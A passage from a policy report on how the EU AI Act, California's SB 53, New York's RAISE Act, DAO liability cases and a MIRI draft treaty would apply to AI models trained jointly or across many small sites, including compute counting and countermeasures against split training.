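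Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties:

| Duty of the provider | Up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to 10²⁵ FLOP, open source | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
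| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

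The open-source exemptions apply only if anyone is free to use, change and pass on the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires very large users to ask for separate permission. The provider may sell optional support but may not charge for the model. Covenant-72B, whose weights anyone can download and use, could qualify. Pluralis plans a network whose users would pay for access and never receive the weights, so it could not qualify.

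### Who the provider is when many parties develop a model

The European Commission's guidelines give one example of joint development, in which different people or organisations develop a model for "a collaborative or consortium", which then places it on the market. The Commission would usually regard the coordinator as the provider, though the group itself might be the provider. It says this needs a case-by-case assessment but does not explain how it would choose between them.

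*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that who counts as the provider depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements", but the guidelines themselves don't mention contracts. An agreement that names one member as the provider would be useful evidence, but the members can't be sure that the Commission would accept it.

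If one company develops a model on behalf of another, which then places it on the market, the second company is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to a website that somebody else runs, the developer is the provider, not the website's owner. By the same logic, lending chips to somebody else's project should not make the lender a provider. Prime Intellect, rather than the people who lent it servers, would therefore answer for its models. For Project Tapestry, the most likely provider is the AI Alliance, which hosts the project and plans to integrate its work centrally. If the members set up a separate organisation to own and publish the model, that organisation would be the more likely provider.

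A consortium might place its model on the market earlier than it expects. The Commission treats a model as on the market once its developer makes it available to another business in the EU that will build on it. In Tapestry's design, every site receives the latest base model each cycle. A French institute that only trains this model for the consortium is arguably one of its developers, and the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But if the institute also builds a commercial chatbot from the base model, it looks more like a customer. The duties for the base model could then begin before the joint run ends. This is an inference from the guidelines, which do not cover this case.

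### Which computation counts

No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that most estimates cover only the final large training run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of training data. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10²³, only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights counts.

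The most important rule for joint training is that a provider creating a model by combining or averaging weights must count the computation that went into all of them, regardless of who owned the chips. This covers DiLoCo, in which sites train separately and average their updates. It should also cover FlexOlmo, which assembles modules trained by different owners.

It is less clear how to count reinforcement learning done partly on outside machines. In INTELLECT-2, outside machines generated the attempts from which the model learned, and did about four times as much computation as the training cluster. The Commission counts computation used to generate training data, including data the developer later discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it treats these attempts as training data, a company that published them all could omit about four fifths of the computation from its total.

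The guidelines also don't cover rejected updates. In Covenant-72B, peers sent about 44 per cent more updates than the project merged. If a similar project counted 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its merged updates alone, including the rejected ones would raise the total to just over 10²⁵.

Providers can estimate the total in two ways. The first formula uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their top speed and U is the share of that speed they achieved. The other formula uses the number of weights P and training tokens D. It is an approximation for dense language models, which use all their weights for every token:

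C ≈ 6 × P × D

A coordinator may use either formula, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The hardware formula requires figures from every site, while the second, where it applies, requires only the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. In the 2025 test of Gauntlet, the program that scores peers' updates, the team knew only that the peers had processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens. An estimate of 150 billion would have met the standard only if the true figure was between 105 and 195 billion, so even the best estimate might have missed it. That model was far too small for this to matter legally, but a large network with equally imprecise records could not show which side of the threshold it was on.

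### Five institutions with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each

Suppose five institutions jointly train a language model. Each contributes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of the threshold for systemic risk, and they merge all their updates.

The Act counts the total compute used to train the model, which is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it presumes systemic risk. Three of the institutions would have stayed below the threshold with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but any four would have exceeded it. Under these rules, splitting training compute among institutions does not avoid the threshold if the pieces end up in one model and the provider reports them honestly.

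The provider, which will usually be the coordinator, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the run crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If all five institutions commit their full share in January, the two weeks begin in January, even if training starts in June. If they join one by one, the two weeks begin when the fourth commits. The coordinator must state the total to two significant figures and explain how it reached that figure.

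The coordinator could reasonably argue that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though OpenAI has not disclosed the figure. If that is right, this run would be smaller than a leading run from more than three years ago. The Commission would consider test results as well as how far the total exceeds the threshold. However, the coordinator has the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and promising good safeguards would not exempt it from them.

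Those duties extend to every site. The provider of such a model must protect the weights and the machines they are on. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, treats theft of the weights as a serious incident. The coordinator would therefore have to report a break-in at any of the five institutions. It can do this only if the members have agreed to tell it about break-ins and to let it check their security.

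If the five have no coordinator, they might write the software together and have their machines average the updates among themselves. The collaboration itself might then be the provider, since the words "other body" in the Act's definition seem broad enough to include a group without legal form. But nobody would have authority to notify the Commission on its behalf, and it is unclear who would pay a fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a group with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million.

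The Commission would probably look at who published the model. An institution that helped to develop the model and released it under its own name would fit the definition of a provider fairly well. If all five did so, each might be a provider. If the model were published from an anonymous account, it might legally have a provider, but nobody could find them.

The legal duties of European companies that build products on the model depend partly on its licence. If the developers first released the model outside the EU and did not clearly rule out its use there, they remain responsible for it, even if no regulator can enforce the law against them. If they did rule it out, a company that puts the model into a European product anyway becomes its provider. A network could therefore shift its legal duties to such companies by adding a sentence to its licence that excludes use in the EU.

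### When a partner that changes a model becomes its provider

Partners in a consortium may want to adapt the shared model for their own use. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used for the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

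For the five institutions' model, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any of them contributed to the joint run. A partner that fine-tuned the model for its own language would almost certainly stay below it. That partner might have duties as the maker of an AI product, but it would not have to assess the changed model's systemic risks, even though a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. If it did exceed the limit, it would take on all the duties for a model with systemic risk. For less powerful models, a modifier has to document only its own changes and data.

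California considered a fixed limit instead. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a separate covered model if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. The EU's relative limit suits small models better, because much less computation can make a big difference to them.

The EU's limit works less well when institutions train a model one after another. For example, one institution might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publish it, and an unrelated one might continue the training with another 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second institution used less than a third of the original computation, so by the rule of thumb it is not a provider. The first is responsible only for work done by it or on its behalf.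 On a literal reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission could respond by treating the two as a collaboration or by designating the model as having systemic risk.

### Applying the EU rules to Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly five times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. INTELLECT-1, with about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Pluralis-8B, with 3.1 × 10²², fall below both. Few of the duties therefore apply to the open networks so far, even on a strict count.

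Covenant AI, which planned the run and published the model, is the most plausible provider. It gave the weights away, but it is a start-up and earned tokens from the project, so it would struggle to argue that it acted outside any commercial activity. The peers were much like contractors, supplying updates to a project that Covenant AI directed. The holders of Bittensor's three keys did not develop or publish the model.

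Even if the open-source exemptions apply, Covenant AI still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. An accurate summary would be hard to write because Gauntlet lets peers train on text that Covenant AI did not assign to them. The European Commission makes allowances for models released before August 2025 whose training data is partly unknown, but Covenant-72B came out in March 2026. Future networks could avoid the problem by requiring peers to declare any text they add, although a dishonest peer could leave something out.

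A group that continued training Covenant-72B would become the provider of the new version after about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP of further training, or roughly 370 billion tokens. This is a realistic amount for an open network.

### What the Commission can enforce

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

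These powers work best against a company that runs its model as an online service. An order to stop distributing Covenant-72B would leave all existing copies in place. The powers are also barely two months old, so the Commission has had little time to apply its consortium example to a real dispute.

The guidelines interpret only the AI Act and do not cover EU liability law. A provider that meets all its duties under the Act might still have to pay someone its model has harmed, and a contributor that isn't a provider might still face a claim.

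### Developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to "frontier developers" since 1 January 2026. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

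All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their risk assessments. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

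New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, the amended act uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

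| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market | Whoever trains the model or starts to | Whoever trains the model |
| Computation | 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | No condition | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | Over $500 million for the strictest duties |
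| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Neither state's law would cover the five institutions' model, which reaches 15 per cent of the threshold, or Covenant-72B, which reaches about half a per cent. The trillion-weight model that Bittensor's supporters announced in April would have exceeded the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Whoever trained it would have had to publish information and report incidents in California. But a network without revenue is not a large developer, so it would not have needed a risk plan, and the attorney general could not have used SB 53's penalty clause against it.

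The original New York test would have suited such a network better because it measured spending on computation, but a regulator would still have had to decide whether money that dozens of peers spent on their own chips counted as the network's spending.

Pooling creates a similar problem in California. Suppose five companies each contribute 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶. The model is above the threshold, but no single company has used that much computing power. A coordinator that directs all the machines could reasonably count as having used the full amount. Without a coordinator, each company could argue that it is not a frontier developer. The EU avoids this argument because it counts the total for the model and then identifies its provider.

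A consortium can also avoid the revenue condition more easily than a company can. Affiliates are businesses under common control, and independent institutions don't become affiliates just by working together. If five rich companies trained a model through a new non-profit that none of them controlled, the non-profit might have hardly any revenue. The state could still argue that the companies themselves had trained the model.

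### How US courts have treated token-holder organisations

In several cryptocurrency cases, American courts have been unsympathetic to the idea, which some online groups hope is true, that a group can escape the law by having no legal form. The cases concerned decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members run a project through software on a blockchain and typically vote with tokens.

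In CFTC v. Ooki DAO, the US derivatives regulator sued the group behind a trading platform that offered leveraged trades without a licence. The founders had transferred control from their company to token holders. The regulator defined the DAO as an unincorporated association of token holders who had voted, and served the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. In December 2022, after the regulator had also served the two founders, a federal judge in California accepted this method of service and found that the group could be sued under state law. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to shut down.

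Summer Mersinger, one of the regulator's commissioners, had objected to basing membership on voting, arguing that it was arbitrary and would discourage people from taking part in governance. The judgment was against the DAO, so the court did not decide how much an ordinary voter might have to pay.

Samuels v. Lido DAO came closer to that question. Andrew Samuels had lost money on tokens of Lido, a service that lets people earn rewards on their holdings of the cryptocurrency ether. He sued the DAO and four investment firms that held its tokens. In November 2024 another federal judge in California ruled that Lido could plausibly be a general partnership. Under California law, people form one when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to create a partnership. The judge let Samuels pursue Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly as partners, because Samuels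 had alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, for lack of similar allegations. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone was a partner.

Each partner in a partnership can be liable for its entire debt. In 2023, a federal court in San Diego allowed users of bZx, the predecessor of Ooki, to pursue a negligence claim against alleged partners after a thief stole about $55 million from the platform. A claim over harm from an AI model might also rest on negligence.

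None of these cases involved people who contributed computing power to an AI model, so applying the rulings to such contributors is an inference. Ordinary peers in a network like Covenant-72B's seem fairly unlikely to count as partners. California presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the share is payment for services as a contractor. Covenant AI's peers received tokens for useful updates, which looks more like a contractor's pay than an owner's profit. A peer could still be liable for its own misconduct, such as deliberately sending a harmful update.

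The risk would be greater in Pluralis's planned network, where contributors would share the revenue from the model. If they also voted on how to train it and who could use it, they would look much more like co-owners of a business. In principle, someone who contributed a single gaming graphics card could then face a claim for all the damage, although a plaintiff would be more likely to sue the contributors with the most money.

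Bittensor's token holders have no vote on the network's rules, which makes it harder to argue that they run the business together. The three key holders have far more control. Bittensor's plan for sharing power would let some large token holders block proposals, which would put them in a position closer to that of the investors in Lido. Making a network less dependent on a few people may therefore expose more people to lawsuits.

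A plaintiff would also have to show that the group did something wrong and that this caused the harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat training compute as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable. A coordinator that knew the total would then find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable than a peer that saw only its own share.

Groups can reduce these risks by adopting a legal form. Since July 2024, Wyoming has allowed DAOs with at least 100 members to register as nonprofit associations. Such an association can sign contracts and appear in court, and its members are not liable for its debts merely for being members. A training network that registered would give regulators somebody to contact. But if the association owned little and its members were protected, a person harmed by its model might win in court and still collect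 almost nothing.

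## Compute thresholds and a proposed treaty to register small clusters

The laws in Europe, California and New York apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. Nobody can measure this from outside, because the weights of a finished model show how large it is but not how much text it processed in training. If the developer doesn't disclose the amount of computation, a regulator has no figure to check. Rules on the size of computing clusters could help, because a cluster is a physical object that an inspector can find before training starts.

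### Two kinds of threshold

A training threshold counts the total operations that go into a model. A cluster threshold counts how many operations a set of chips can carry out per second. The two are connected by time. If a cluster has n chips, each with a top speed of s operations a second, and achieves a share u of that speed, it reaches a training threshold C after

t = C / (n × s × u)

The training threshold defines which runs need permission, and inspectors use the cluster threshold to decide where to look. Without a cluster rule, a government depends on developers to report their own runs. If it knows about every cluster above a certain size, it can work out at least how long a smaller one, working alone, would need to cross the training threshold. A cluster rule isn't enough on its own, because the same chips can be used to forecast the weather or answer questions with an old model.

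Compute structuring exploits the gap between the training threshold and the cluster threshold. The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. A training threshold still applies in law to the whole of a run split across sites, but every site may fall below the cluster threshold. If no site has to report, nobody outside the project can add up the total, and the training threshold becomes hard to enforce.

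### What became of the American reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a training threshold as well as its cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. According to the passages quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as genomes.

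The cluster threshold was too high to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model, even without splitting the run. A cluster just below 10²⁰ operations a second, running at half its top speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster. Data Center Dynamics also noted that the order did not specify the numerical precision of the operations. An H100 carries out twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on which were counted.

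The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order's reporting requirements, but does not appear to have completed it before President Trump revoked the order. The rule would probably have raised the order's minimum link speed of 100 gigabits a second, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives a minimum of 300 for the order and the proposed rule together. The laws in the EU, California and New York have training thresholds but no register of clusters.

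### A treaty with much lower limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose far stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and believe that AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt in progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They concede that neither country is ready to sign.

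The draft treats training runs according to their size:

| Training computation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than a tenth of the computation in the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because training methods improve each year, so the same computation produces a more capable model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these can be downloaded freely and can't be recalled, so the treaty restricts how much further anyone may train them.

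Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B all fall in the middle band, so each would have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility". An open network has no such facility. Under the draft, ways of dividing a run among machines also count as training methods, so a project could use DiLoCo above 10²² FLOP only if the treaty's technical body had put it on the list.

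### Why the limit for clusters is 16 H100s

The draft treaty requires countries to declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and keep it in a monitored facility. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which avoids the ambiguity in Biden's order.

The formula for t explains much of the choice. With 8-bit operations and half the top speed, 16 H100s achieve about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need a week to reach the monitored band and two years to reach the ban. Scher and colleagues give these times for other sizes, along with the date by which they expect authorities to have found such clusters:

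| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Cost also influenced the choice of 16 H100s as the limit. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. Satellites can pick out a site with 10,000 chips and sometimes one with 1,000, but to find smaller sites the authorities depend on owners' reports, sales records, informants and undercover purchases. Scher and colleagues expect even the limit of 16 to be hard to enforce. The treaty gives countries 120 days to declare all their clusters, but Scher and colleagues allow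 two years for the smallest in their own timetable, so many countries would probably miss the legal deadline.

The draft treaty covers split training. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links, or "are networked to perform workloads together". Fifty small sites sharing a training run would therefore count as a single large cluster, and the draft forbids countries from breaking up clusters to avoid declaring them. But authorities have to discover that the sites are working together before they can apply the definition.

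### What it would cost owners and users

Most people would notice little change at first, because existing AI services could continue. They would miss out on the better general-purpose models that developers would otherwise have built, although the treaty body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The owner of a large data centre could keep it but would have to admit inspectors. A university department or start-up with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be a heavy burden, since many organisations already rent chips in the cloud. But it would be a bigger change for a hospital that bought its own machines to keep patients' records on the premises. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working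 one until an official had witnessed its destruction, and owners could not sell its parts without permission.

The limit also covers more owners than one would expect from the price of H100s. Each peer in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 chips, which together are as fast as about 18 H100s, so a single modern server can exceed the limit. Someone who lent one gaming card to a network like Pluralis-8B would probably also own part of a covered cluster, because the draft counts chips working on the same task together.

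The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict researchers most heavily. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. If that continued, the authorities would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. That would mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Their draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable. Critics of this ban would need to explain how a limit on clusters could last without it.

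### How far split training weakens the limit

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Robi Rahman, also of MIRI, May 2026) finds that training split across many small sites could exceed the computation limits in the draft treaty and in existing laws, which weakens any rule based on cluster size.

This finding comes from a simulation. Its formulas are based on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used about a hundredth of the computation that some of his cases would use. He also assumes that the developer has enough good text, up to tens of trillions of different tokens, which is more than anyone has gathered from the open web. A developer with less would have to repeat text and would get a worse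 model.

A split run can also cross a compute threshold without producing a model as capable as that much computation would normally allow. In Rahman's simulation, a split run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model only about as good as a well-planned run in one data centre could produce with a fifth as many. That smaller figure, 2 × 10²⁵, is roughly what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. His conclusion that split training can match the best current models is therefore too strong for the largest runs. There is better evidence that split training can reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is only about twice what Covenant-72B used.

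The treaty would itself make slow training more attractive. Today a developer who trains for too long falls behind a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. A formula from earlier work by Epoch AI sets the longest sensible run at

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, as natural logarithms. At current rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6 per cent a year, software by 50 per cent and spending by 3 per cent. T then rises to about two years. Inspectors would also have longer to discover the run, so a cheating developer might prefer to finish sooner. Rahman calculates that even six months would be enough to exceed the limits.

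### Which countermeasures would help

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work once in place, and by their burden on everyone else:

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower scheme | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
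| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four and also financial investigation, which he does not rate. The ratings are his own judgements, not results of the simulation.

A chip's memory limits how much of a model it can hold, which matters a great deal in split training. A rule that counts only speed ignores this limit. Rahman proposes that owners should also have to register a cluster if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. He criticises the draft treaty for lacking such a threshold, but a later version has it.

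Rahman estimates that the limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. A government or a rich company could afford the extra cost, but would have more trouble hiding the extra sites. If each site independently has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that authorities find at least one that year is 45 per cent with 30 sites and 95 per cent with 150. The chance is lower if the operator is a state that can put its sites on military bases.

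The burden may be greater than Rahman suggests. He notes that a standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory, far below the limit, but that figure is for H100s. A server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes.

Under a chip register, owners would report every chip they hold, sell or scrap. The register would list each company's chips together wherever they were, giving a government the total that it cannot get from separate small sites. Split training is also less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips, and a larger purchase is harder to keep out of the records.

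Rahman's register would go further than the treaty. The draft tracks new AI chips from the factory to a declared cluster, but it requires countries to make only "reasonable efforts" to track existing chips outside such clusters. Scher and colleagues considered registering all of these existing chips but decided against it, because they expect few to remain once the authorities have found the clusters. Rahman's results are a reason to reconsider, since small sites are the ones the draft leaves unregistered.

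A private company would find it hard to buy thousands of chips secretly, but a state could leave its own programme out of the register or make chips in its own factories. China has a growing chip industry, so other governments would want access to the factories as well as the register. Chips sold before the register began may never appear in it, and even a complete register would show only who has the chips, not what they compute.

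**Rewards for whistleblowers.** A hundred sites need more people to buy, install and repair machines than one site does, and any of them could report unauthorised training. Rahman proposes a scheme to encourage such reports, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme. That programme protects informants from retaliation and pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar protection and rewards to people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman's scheme could start immediately because it needs no new hardware.

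The rewards would depend on the size of the fines. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so an informant would get at most $300,000, less than some AI engineers earn in a year. Persuading them to risk their careers would require larger fines or a fixed reward.

MIRI's two papers differ on how well whistleblowing works against states. Rahman rates it low because a scheme run by one country can hardly reach employees of a secret programme in another. Scher and colleagues rate it very useful for checking on other countries and only somewhat useful at home. Their draft treaty would offer informants and their families asylum and safe passage. They also expect many people to be worried about AI by the time countries sign such a treaty. Asylum would help those who can leave the country, but someone under surveillance or with relatives within the government's reach may still stay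 silent.

**Short-notice inspections.** Inspectors who enter one site may find evidence that leads to the others. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year between 2011 and 2022. Because training with methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo continues when a site disappears, he advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time instead of one by one.

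The treaty's procedure would make this difficult. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but other members may demand at most 20 inspections a year on its territory. At that rate, inspecting a hundred sites would take five years. Each demand also requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single country can block an inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it.

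These limits matter most when a state is the suspect. If a private company is cheating without its government's support, the police can search as many buildings as a court allows. The United States and China would rely heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other, and the draft gives both countries all the information the treaty body collects.

**Financial investigation.** A large split run requires millions or even billions of dollars' worth of chips, plus rent, electricity and wages. Money-laundering investigators already look for payments divided to stay below a limit, and they could look for divided chip purchases in the same way. Rahman expects this to work well against private organisations in market economies, whose banks and suppliers keep records. It would work less well against a state that pays from a secret budget and controls its own banks. Honest companies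 would have to disclose more of their purchases, so the rules would need to specify who may see this information.

Rahman rejects the two measures aimed at the internet. A cap on connection speeds would slow split training considerably, which is why it rates highly against private actors. But the cap would have to be far below the speeds that households have now, and there are too many customers to check. Monitoring traffic would burden people less but reveal almost nothing. Encryption hides the content, so an observer sees only how much data goes where, and a small site may need to send and receive no more data than a household does. Rahman says further research might find a usable signal.

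### Whether thresholds are worth keeping

Well before these proposals appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball doubted that compute thresholds could last. His autumn 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, accepts them as a temporary way to identify the few biggest developers but sees a dilemma in keeping them longer. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt those companies, it misses smaller models that have become as capable as earlier, larger ones. In Ball's example, models with 8 billion weights matched GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release.

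The figures in MIRI's papers support both halves of the dilemma. If chips keep giving 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, the $500,000 cluster of 2025 will cost about $100,000 in 2030. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. The threshold should therefore rise over time if the law is meant to cover whichever models are most advanced, and fall if it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger. The draft treaty is meant to avoid this problem by slowing progress in both chips and methods, and its director could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. These measures answer Ball's technical point by adding the kind of control he objects to.

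Ball also argues that evaders can use a threshold to work out how small to make the pieces. He had in mind a rule that would make data centres check the identity of large customers. When he wrote, nobody knew whether developers could train a model across sites with different owners or different chips. Separate owners have since jointly trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and Google has mixed two generations of its chips, which strengthens his argument. However, the argument applies to limits on a single site or customer, and a limit on the whole model still applies to a company that reports honestly.

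His third argument is that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers by computing for longer during use, and training thresholds don't count that computation. Scher and colleagues concede that this trend could undermine their treaty if countries wait too long to sign it.

Whether these objections defeat a threshold depends on its purpose. Under the European and American laws, it has to sort companies with offices, customers and a reputation to lose. Such companies seldom find it worthwhile to scatter a run merely to avoid paperwork, so the threshold mostly works even if a determined cheat could evade it. The treaty has to stop every cheat, including governments, and Rahman agrees that a cluster threshold cannot do that on its own. He adds other checks. Ball would instead give up trying to control development and prepare institutions to live with its results, because he fears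 that strict control would work like the war on drugs and drive developers out of sight.

Kryś and colleagues take a position between these two. They accept that low-communication training makes compute structuring easier, but expect the quantity and quality of chips to matter as much as before. Large companies can adopt any method that volunteers invent and run it on more hardware. The most advanced chips are also too expensive for most people, partly because of their very fast memory, which can account for nearly half the cost. They suggest that export controls should pay more attention to this memory and to the links inside a server, which makes sense because the new methods need less traffic between sites but still rely on fast chips within each one.

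The efficiency penalty strengthens their case, because a scattered project needs more chips than a concentrated one and so suffers more from a shortage. But a control that slows a country's leading companies may still let through too many chips to enforce a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, 100,000 H100s in one cluster could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours. Smuggling on that scale also somewhat supports Ball's warning about strict controls.

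Export controls also depend on government policy, which can change. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule capped chip sales to most of the world and restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, and BIS, the responsible agency, issued guidance the same day on preventing the diversion of American chips. The administration then planned a new rule but withdrew it in March 2026. A former official quoted by Freifeld (2026) attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration.

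## Checks by cloud providers, chips and training records

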